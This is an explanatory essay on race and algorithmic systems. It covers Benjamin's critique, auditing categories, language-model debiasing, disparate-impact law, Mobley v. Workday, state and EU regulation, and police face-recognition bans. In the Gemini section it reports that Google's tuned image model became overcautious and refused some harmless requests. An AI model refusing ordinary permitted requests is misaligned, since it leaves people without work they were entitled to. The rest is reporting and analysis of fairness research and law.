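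The choice can change the result of an audit. Suppose the manager in the example saw 400 applicants as Black, but 80 of them had ticked "White" on the form. An auditor who used the forms would find a hiring rate of 20 percent for Black applicants and about 38 percent for White applicants. The measured gap would be 18 points instead of 20, and the weights would be slightly wrong too. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to keep using racial categories, but to choose the dimension that fits the question and explain the choice.

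Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes argued in 2019 that a program that ignores race can repeat existing inequality, while one that uses official racial categories helps preserve the categories that produced that inequality. They proposed that a program first look for segregation in the data, such as groups who live apart and seldom mix. Designers could then reduce disparities between those groups without asking anyone's race.

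This would work well for inequalities that follow segregation, such as poor schools or polluted air, but much less well for prejudice based on a person's name or face. In the hiring example, the program would find Eastside and Westside, and reweighing by district would equalise them. But the manager also treated Black and White people differently within each district, so a gap of about 11 points between Black and White applicants would remain in the weighted records. A program that also had access to names might learn that gap.

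Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann criticised causal models of fairness in 2020. These models use arrows to show causes, for example from race to neighbourhood and from neighbourhood to a loan decision. Researchers use them to ask whether the same person would have got the loan if their race had been different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued, mainly with sex as their example, that such a model can misdescribe a social category by treating some of the things that make up the category as its effects.

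Virginia's old racial laws, for example, restricted Black people's marriage and schooling. Someone who became "White" but remained under all of those restrictions would not have been White in the sense that mattered in Virginia. If that is right, race is not a separate attribute that a researcher can change while holding everything else constant.

Experiments with names are still useful. Swapping Emily for Lakisha on a résumé shows how an employer reacts to the name, though not the total effect of being Black on someone's career. The objection helps explain why audits of language models found such different results with names, dialect and explicit labels, since each captures a different part of what race means to people.

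Dancy and Saucier (2021), in *AI and Blackness*, go further and argue that AI ethics has to move beyond bias and representation altogether, because anti-Black racism is built into the idea of the human that designers start from. This is hard to test, but they offer one piece of evidence from ConceptNet, a network of related words whose developers had already tried to remove racial and gender bias. "Black man" was still more closely related than "man" to terms for something less than human, and "white woman" was much closer to "woman" than "black woman" was.

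This finding rests on little data. ConceptNet had more than 1,000 links for "woman" but nine for "white woman" and none for "black woman", so the software had to estimate the position of "black woman" from other terms. The result could partly reflect how the software handles unfamiliar phrases. The estimate is still a problem if an AI system relies on it, and the attempt to remove bias had not addressed the lack of links.

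### Why auditors need the categories

People usually reply to these critics that nobody can find a racial disparity without sorting people by race. The study of hospital software depended on data showing which patients were Black. If the hospital had deleted that data to be fair, the researchers would have seen sick patients with low scores but no racial pattern.

The French state generally doesn't record race in its census, but researchers there have still tested for hiring discrimination by sending employers matching applications. According to a note in *The New Jim Code*, they found that Christian-sounding names had an advantage over Muslim-sounding names similar to the one White-sounding names had in the United States. The researchers did this without a government list of categories, but they still needed categories of their own because they had to decide which names sounded Muslim. An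 experiment like this also can't show whether a real welfare or hospital system treats one group worse.

Detecting racial bias requires data on race, but that doesn't justify every use of the data. The passbooks that South Africa issued under apartheid recorded people's race, and police officers could demand to see them. A hospital, by contrast, can keep race in a separate file that auditors use to compare outcomes, and withhold that file from the software and staff that decide on treatment.

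The objection that the categories distort the result is harder to answer. Watson-Daniels observes that Benjamin's ideas are difficult to turn into concrete scientific questions, partly because her examples cover so many kinds of technology. Many fairness methods are equally difficult to connect with what scholars of race have learned. One modest way to connect the two is to repeat an audit with more than one definition of race. If a disparity appears whether the auditor classifies people by self-identification, appearance or neighbourhood, the choice of category can't easily explain it.

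### Google's Gemini images

A correction can also fail because it applies a good general rule to the wrong case. Early image generators tended to draw doctors and executives as White men. In 2023, Bloomberg analysed more than 5,000 images made by Stable Diffusion and found that those showing people in well-paid jobs mostly depicted lighter skin. Developers responded by adjusting their models to show a wider range of people when a request didn't specify race.

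Google took this approach with Gemini's image feature, which it launched in February 2024. Within weeks, users who asked for a German soldier from 1943 had received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. The model also drew non-White versions of America's Founding Fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and began to restore that ability in August with a newer model.

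Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Showing a range of people corrects a stereotype when the request is for "a doctor", but in a picture of a Nazi soldier it hides the racism of a state that excluded and murdered people on racial grounds.

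Gemini's correction for bias looks like technological benevolence, since it caused a new problem with race. The failure shows that the model needed to detect when race was relevant to the request. It doesn't show that the original aim was wrong, or that Gemini's pictures were worse overall than those of a generator with no correction.

In 2025, Angelina Wang and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise when to treat groups differently. They argued that fairness research had adopted colour-blindness partly because it is mathematically convenient. Treating groups differently is sometimes correct, as when someone asks whom the American military draft applies to, since the law covers men but not women. Group differences can also matter in judging harm. For example, calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more damage than calling a girl one, because of the stereotype of Muslims as terrorists.

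Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions covering eight kinds of situation and gave them to ten models. They measured whether each model recognised real differences between groups and avoided inventing others. Models that did well on ordinary fairness tests often did badly on these questions, and some common methods of reducing bias made them worse at recognising real differences. Companies have since replaced most of these models, but a test that rewards identical answers for every group would still not detect a failure to recognise real differences.

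Some of the questions, such as those about the draft, had factual answers, while others depended on values. Whether one insult is more harmful than another is partly a moral judgement, so a low score on that kind of question may reflect a disagreement with the researchers rather than a mistake.

### Removing race from inside a language model

Researchers have also tried to remove race from a model's internal calculations. The first attempts used word vectors, the lists of numbers that had linked Black-sounding names with unpleasant words. A researcher could find the direction in which the vectors for two groups differed and subtract it from every word's vector. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that this worked poorly for gender. After the correction, a program could still sort words into their old "male" and "female" groups with at least 85 percent accuracy, because the vectors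 of words with the same stereotype remained close together.

Karvonen and Marks, who found racial gaps when they gave hiring models realistic details about the employer, tried a similar idea inside large language models. As a model reads a résumé, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers. Suppose there were only two numbers, and otherwise identical résumés averaged (4, 7) with White-sounding names and (2, 7) with Black-sounding ones. Only the first number changes with the name. Setting it to 3 for every résumé removes the difference and leaves the second number, which might represent experience, unchanged.

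In real models the difference is spread over thousands of numbers, but the principle is the same. The edit reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1 point, with little loss of general ability. Telling the models not to discriminate had been much less reliable. The researchers found the direction with simple made-up examples, and the edit still worked on realistic applications.

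Sibo Ma and colleagues got a less encouraging result the same year when they switched off parts of a small Llama model that contributed to racial bias. Bias fell in the situation they had used to choose those parts, but much less in others. A model corrected for financial decisions remained biased about commercial transactions. They concluded that models represent racial bias partly as a general idea and partly as many separate associations. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different methods and tasks. But an edit tested on résumés may not also work on mortgages.

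Both methods still need racial categories, because someone has to choose the examples that mark a person as Black or White. An edit based on first names might not remove bias against a dialect. It could also remove information that the model needs for other tasks. A model doesn't need information about race to rank résumés, but it does need it to help a tenant judge whether her landlord has discriminated against her. A company could apply the edit only to its hiring tool, but a general chatbot would first have to identify which kind of question it had been asked. Gemini's images of soldiers show what can happen when a chatbot gets this wrong.

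## Refusal, redesign, audits and law

Even after a company removes racial bias from its hiring software, Benjamin wants people to question whether the company should use it to decide whom to hire, and sometimes to reject the software altogether. In the last chapter of her book, she proposes activism, community research, slower development and stricter inspection. Other critics would rather improve the systems from within or judge each one by its effects. Governments have also passed laws on these systems.

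### Abolitionist tools

Benjamin takes the word "abolitionist" from the movement to end prisons, which took it from the campaign against slavery. Prison abolitionists want to move money from police and prisons into schools, jobs and mental health care. Benjamin stresses that they want to build alternatives as well as close prisons. She uses "abolitionist tools" for anything that helps people resist or replace a discriminatory system, including software, stories and art.

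Appolition, an app that turned users' spare change into bail money, has the clearest results. Kortney Ziegler proposed it on Twitter in July 2017 and launched it with Tiffany Mikell that November. They hoped to enrol 600 people at launch, but 8,000 signed up. By the time Benjamin wrote, the app had raised $230,000, and local groups had used the money to free more than 65 people, at about $3,500 each. Courts return bail when a case ends, so the same money can later free somebody else.

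American jails held about 700,000 people on an average day, so the app could hardly reduce the jail population. But spending a few weeks at home instead of in jail can save someone's job, and donors could help without waiting for a legislature to act.

Another of Benjamin's examples is a parody map that Brian Clifton, Sam Lavigne and Francis Tseng made for *The New Inquiry* magazine in 2017. It forecast white-collar crime by city block, much as PredPol forecast burglary. They also averaged the LinkedIn photographs of 7,000 executives to produce the face of a likely offender, a White man. The audience laughed when Benjamin showed the map at Harvard, according to Zong's *A New Jim Code?* (2019). The parody illustrates how a crime map depends on which crimes its makers decide to count. Benjamin admits that it "remains to be seen" whether projects like this can change how society treats crime.

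### Community data projects

Benjamin founded the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab at Princeton in 2018. It is named after the journalist who used statistics to document lynching in *The Red Record* (1895). Benjamin said in a profile by Princeton University (2021) that researchers should be "as rigorous about the stories as they are the statistics".

She has evidence for that advice. Stanford researchers found that shocking figures on racial disparities in policing and prisons made people more punitive. People who already think of Black men as criminals may take a high imprisonment rate as confirmation. The researchers recommended explaining how institutions produce the disparity, and Benjamin wants such explanations to be part of data work from the start.

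The Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab hires undergraduates to work with community organisations for eight weeks at a time, according to its *Community Orgs* page. Students have mapped the companies involved in monitoring immigrants and developed tools for small business owners who have been in prison. How to Citizen's *Justice Begins with Imagination* also mentions guides to Black maternal mental health and resources for tenants facing eviction. In 2020 the lab created the Pandemic Portal, which Princeton University's *2020 Rapid Response Grant* (2020) describes as a source of educational material on the inequalities that Covid-19 exposed.

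These accounts describe what the students made but don't report what happened to the people who used it. A follow-up study of the eviction project, for instance, could measure how many tenants used the resources and how many kept their homes. Without such evidence, the lab's main demonstrated result is that small organisations got research help they might not have been able to afford.

Residents can also start a project themselves. In *Community-driven data science practices* (2026), community members and mathematicians together describe two partnerships. One, SToPA, began when residents asked for an analysis of their own town's policing data, and the researchers then looked for ways to extend the work to other places. The other, VECINA, concerns environmental justice. Starting with residents gives them a say in which question the analysts ask, though the town still decides whether to act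 on the answer.

The Our Data Bodies project interviewed people in three US cities about living under surveillance and produced a *Digital Defense Playbook*. Tawana Petty, an activist in Detroit, said the team had left out some of the strategies people use, to protect them. This is sensible if the police might read the playbook, but outsiders then can't check whether those strategies work.

### Refusal, slower development and imagination

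Benjamin doesn't think individuals can solve the problem by opting out. In her introduction, she mentions Silicon Valley parents who make nannies sign "no-phone contracts" and send their children to schools without screens. Most families can't do that, and someone who needs welfare or a job can't easily refuse the software that handles the application.

Benjamin therefore prefers collective refusal. Students in Brooklyn walked out over an online teaching program designed by Facebook, saying it left them staring at computers for hours. Thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in June 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract, as Computer Weekly's *Ruha Benjamin, author, Race After Technology* recounts.

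That victory was limited, because other contractors continued the Pentagon project and Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons in 2025. Benjamin had already warned against relying on employees' sympathies. She noted that technology workers protested against drones and the separation of migrant families, but not against software for policing Black neighbourhoods.

More recently, Benjamin has pointed to local campaigns against data centres. According to the UCC Media Justice Ministry, in September 2026 she cited research showing that two out of three targeted projects had been blocked or delayed. A delay can be a success if the developer abandons or changes the plans, but it may only postpone the same building. The figure also measures resistance to construction, which affects neighbours of every race, so it provides little evidence about discriminatory software.

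Benjamin also wants companies to work more slowly. She told Computer Weekly that developers have no incentive to slow down and consider whom a product might harm. Her book's model was OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to building advanced AI first. OpenAI has since become one of the main competitors in a very fast race, which suggests that voluntary promises aren't enough. But slowness also harms people when, for example, a hospital takes an extra year to replace a biased formula.

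Benjamin's most distinctive proposal is to treat imagination as a political resource. In an interview with Hesselbein (2025), she said that imagination isn't always good, because eugenics was also a vision of the future. She wants people to make some present arrangements, such as homelessness or paying for health care, unimaginable and to say what they want instead. Her examples include worker-owned online platforms and Breonna's Garden, a virtual space that artists and technologists created with the family of Breonna Taylor, whom police killed in 2020.

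Ong reports that in Singapore in November 2026, Benjamin called for "abundant imagination" and argued that technology leaders benefit when people think AI has a will of its own. This helps explain why she spends so much time on art and fiction. If officials assume that every city needs a crime forecast, they will compare only forecasts. Someone has to suggest an alternative, such as lighting the vacant lots, though imagining an alternative doesn't show whether it works.

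### Why diverse teams aren't enough

Many companies have responded to biased products by promising to hire more diverse programmers. Benjamin calls a more diverse team "an inadequate solution", because the people who notice a problem still work for a business that has to sell its products. She quotes Jason Mars, a Black computer scientist who faced this pressure even though he ran his own company. He thought it would be interesting to give his app a Black man's voice, but he didn't want to "create friction" with customers.

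Benjamin told Computer Weekly that the industry's culture seems to override people's backgrounds and that workers with narrow expertise have little reason to think about the wider effects of their work.

An experiment by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, published in 2020, supports Benjamin. About 400 AI engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability, and the researchers randomly varied their training data, incentives and reminders about bias. Women and members of minorities didn't write less biased programs than their colleagues. Better training data made much more difference. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so combining predictions from different groups improved the results.

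The experiment gave every engineer the same task, so it couldn't test whether a diverse team would choose a different task or notice a failure sooner. Joy Buolamwini began her work on face recognition after software failed to detect her own face, and Caroline Hunter recognised what Polaroid's passbook picture meant. Diverse hiring also gives more people a fair chance at well-paid jobs, which is a good reason for it regardless of its effect on the code.

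### Independent audits

Benjamin wants "equity audits" of new and existing technologies. She insists they be "independent and enforceable", meaning that the company doesn't control the auditor and must act on the findings. She also wants auditors to ask when an AI system is the right answer, which they can't determine by checking error rates alone.

The best argument for audits is that they have already worked without much legal force. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved their products after *Gender Shades* reported their error rates. The hospital software's manufacturer helped test a better target for its predictions after Obermeyer and colleagues reported the bias. In both cases the researchers had a clear measure of the fault, and the companies could fix it without giving up their products.

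New York City's hiring law shows how weak a compulsory audit can be. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish the results by race and sex. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found only 18 published audits. The other employers may still have been complying, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide whether their tools qualify. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17.

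A better law would cover any tool that affects who gets an interview and give a regulator the records to check. Auditors also need to look at how a tool works where it is used. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, advises employers to test tools on their own data and monitor the effects after deployment (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, in *Our Tech, Our Future*). This advice fits the audits of language models, in which adding a company's name and culture changed the results.

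### Better engineering within existing institutions

Improving a system can help people much sooner than changing the institution that uses it. In the hospital study, predicting illness as well as cost removed most of the measured bias without a reorganisation of American medicine. A police force can choose a face recognition program with fewer false matches before the argument over police surveillance is settled.

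Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to prove than when a person decides, provided the law makes companies keep the records and open them to inspection. An investigator can rerun a program thousands of times with different applicants, which nobody can do with a manager's decision, and can examine the training data and the outcome the program was trained to predict.

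This is a strong answer to Benjamin's point that automation leaves no racist boss to report, but the institution still decides which faults to fix. British police dropped a partial remedy for their biased face searches because it produced fewer leads. Engineers could have told them how many innocent people the change would affect, but couldn't have made them care more about that number than the lost leads.

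### Judging a system by what it does

Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, wants engineers to change what they count as good work. His book *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) grew partly out of a summer project in Memphis. Hendrix (2026) interviewed him about it in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*. Green's team built a model to predict which run-down properties the city should repair, buy or demolish. The team's website stopped working soon after they handed it over because the city didn't have the staff to maintain it. Memphis also lacked the money to act on the predictions, so even perfect predictions would have led to very few house repairs.

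Green calls the usual approach algorithmic formalism, because it judges an algorithm by its mathematical properties, such as accuracy or equal error rates. Algorithmic realism judges it by its effects once people use it. In a talk with the same title as the book, Green, in *Algorithmic Realism*, replaced two common questions:

| Usual question | Green's question |
|---|---|
| How accurate are the program's predictions? | Does using the program help people deal with the problem? |
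| Does the program pass a mathematical test of fairness? | Does it narrow the gaps in wealth and status between people? |

He also argues that, before building anything, data scientists should diagnose the problem, consider possible reforms and ask whether data science has a role in any of them. In Memphis, this might have shown that the city needed a repair budget more than a prediction. After a launch, data scientists should measure the effects and try to reduce any harm.

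Green's proposal fits much of the evidence on risk scores. In Kentucky, an accurate score did little for defendants once judges went back to their old habits, and a test of its accuracy alone would not have shown this. The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is close to what he recommends because it measured what happened when judges saw the score.

Nobody can measure a system's effects until it has affected someone. A city can limit the risk by starting with a small trial and testing accuracy beforehand, since a program that can't recognise faces in a laboratory won't do better on the street. Whoever measures the effects also has to decide whose welfare counts and over what period. A drop in burglaries may appear within months, while the harm from constant police stops may take years to show.

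Benjamin and Green both judge technology by its results. She is quicker to reject a whole kind of system because of its history, while he would decide case by case. His method can still lead to refusal if the trial goes badly or the early diagnosis shows that software would not help.

### What happens after a refusal

When an institution rejects a program, people still have to make the decision the program was making. If a court stops using a risk score, a judge still decides whom to jail, and the New York study found that an algorithm could have jailed fewer people without more missed court dates. If an employer gives up screening software, recruiters go back to reading names on résumés. When Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, its officers still had to decide where to patrol.

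Refusing a technology is easier to defend when the institution can do without the decision the technology informs. A school doesn't need to identify every pupil who walks down a corridor, so it can refuse face recognition without asking a guard to identify them from memory. Illinois removed one such decision in 2023, when it became the first state to abolish cash bail entirely. Its judges no longer set an amount that some defendants can't pay, but they still decide whom to detain and can get those decisions wrong.

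Human bias is a good argument against refusing a tool that has outperformed people in a fair trial, but not for buying an untested one. Benjamin usually compares a system with the just arrangement she would like to see, while vendors usually compare it with a prejudiced official. A buyer should ask which of these they would actually have without the system.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

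American law recognises two main kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group much more than another without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended it. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991.

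A claim has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a substantial difference between groups.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful practice that would exclude fewer people.

Federal guidelines from 1978 gave a rule of thumb for the first step. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, agencies generally treat that as evidence of disparate impact. Suppose a program screens 500 applicants:

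| | Applied | Passed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 300 | 90 | 30 percent |
| Black applicants | 200 | 40 | 20 percent |

Twenty percent divided by 30 percent is 0.67, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. To reach it, the program would have to pass 24 percent of Black applicants, or 48 people instead of 40.

The rule is crude. If the program passed three of ten White applicants and two of ten Black applicants, the ratio would be the same but could easily be due to chance, so courts also look at statistical significance. The rule can also miss real discrimination. In the 2004 résumé experiment, callback rates of 6.5 and 9.7 percent gave a ratio of 0.67, which fails the rule. In the 2022 experiment with large companies, the ratio was about 0.92, which passes, even though only the names differed. At a company with a million applicants, a small gap can deprive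 thousands of people of an interview.

This part of the law suits Benjamin's argument because it is based on outcomes and doesn't require proof of a programmer's intentions. The third step also rewards people who look for better designs.

### The executive orders of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules as far as the law allows. He argued that the rules push employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits, instead of choosing people on merit. This can happen. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the White and Hispanic candidates who passed.

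But the order also removes a check on tests that exclude people for no good reason. An employer with a useful test could already defend it at the second step.

The EEOC told its staff to close the remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The president can't repeal the 1991 law, so workers can still sue, but they now have to do so without the EEOC's investigators. That is a serious handicap when the evidence is inside a company's software. Even before the order, the EEOC hadn't brought a case of its own against an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

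In July 2025 Trump signed another order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it criticises models that changed the race of historical figures, as Gemini had. It also classes "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" as ideological. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to put these requirements into contracts.

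The order covers only government purchases and doesn't limit what companies may sell to anyone else. A supplier can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. Still, companies might avoid testing for racial bias, or stop publishing the results, for fear of losing federal customers. Such tests are compatible with a requirement for accuracy, since a model that underrates Black applicants is inaccurate.

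### Mobley v. Workday

A major American lawsuit over hiring software began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. He sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday says the claims are false (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

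The first problem was whether a software company could be responsible for its customers' decisions. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because it didn't recruit candidates for employers. But she allowed the case to continue on the theory that it was their agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that customers had plausibly delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

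In May 2025 Lin let the age claims go forward as a nationwide collective action, so other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low bar at that stage.

Judge Lin's latest major order, on June 22, 2026, allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. This could protect applicants who live in other states (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Lin dismissed a claim by another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, that the tools discriminated against her as an Asian American, but only because Rowe hadn't asked permission to add it. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's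 *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

These rulings ease one of the main worries about automated decisions, that the vendor and the employer will each blame the other. If the courts ultimately accept Mobley's theory, applicants can sue the company that built the tool and knows most about it. But none of the rulings decides whether the software discriminated. To win his race claim, Mobley will still have to show that Workday's tools, and not its customers' choices, caused a disparity.

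### State laws

States have become more important as federal agencies have retreated. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, and from using postcodes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring and let courts consider whether an employer tested its system for bias.

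In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other services. Companies complained about the cost and the vague duties, and the legislature postponed the law to June 2026. In December 2025 Trump criticised it in an order that also set up a group of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. In May 2026, before the original law had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one due to start in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people that a system was involved, explaining unfavourable decisions and offering human review.

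Notice and explanation help someone whose file contains a mistake, but they do much less against a pattern like the one in the hospital software. A patient who learns her own score can't see that equally sick White patients scored higher. Finding that pattern requires comparing many people, which the original law's regular assessments might have done.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use a person's face or other biometric data to infer race, and systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime from profiling alone. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. These exceptions cover the reasons police most often give for wanting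 the technology.

The EU's AI Act treats software for hiring, lending and many police tasks as high-risk. Developers of this software must check their data for biases likely to cause discrimination, work to correct them, and make human oversight possible. They may also process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This provision helps auditors, who can't find a racial gap without data on race, but many European employers have never collected that data.

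An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply before the technical standards were ready. Until the duties start, people must rely mainly on older laws. A European directive from 2000 prohibits neutral-looking practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good reason, but a rejected applicant has to suspect the software before she can complain about it.

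### Bans on police face recognition

In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, along with several smaller cities. These bans are the clearest examples of the refusal Benjamin recommends, because elected officials rejected the technology for everyone instead of leaving each resident to avoid the cameras.

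Some restrictions on police use of facial recognition didn't last. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, as killings rose. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval. A year later, the state replaced that rule with one allowing police to use programs that scored well in NIST's tests.

Police also found ways around the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had at least five times asked other agencies to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects.

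A ban therefore works only if it also covers searches by outsiders and requires officers to disclose how they identified a suspect. Detroit chose to restrict facial recognition rather than ban it. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit officers had wrongly arrested, police may not arrest anyone based on a face search alone. They also may not put someone in a photo line-up based only on a search result, because a witness may pick the person who merely looks most like the culprit.
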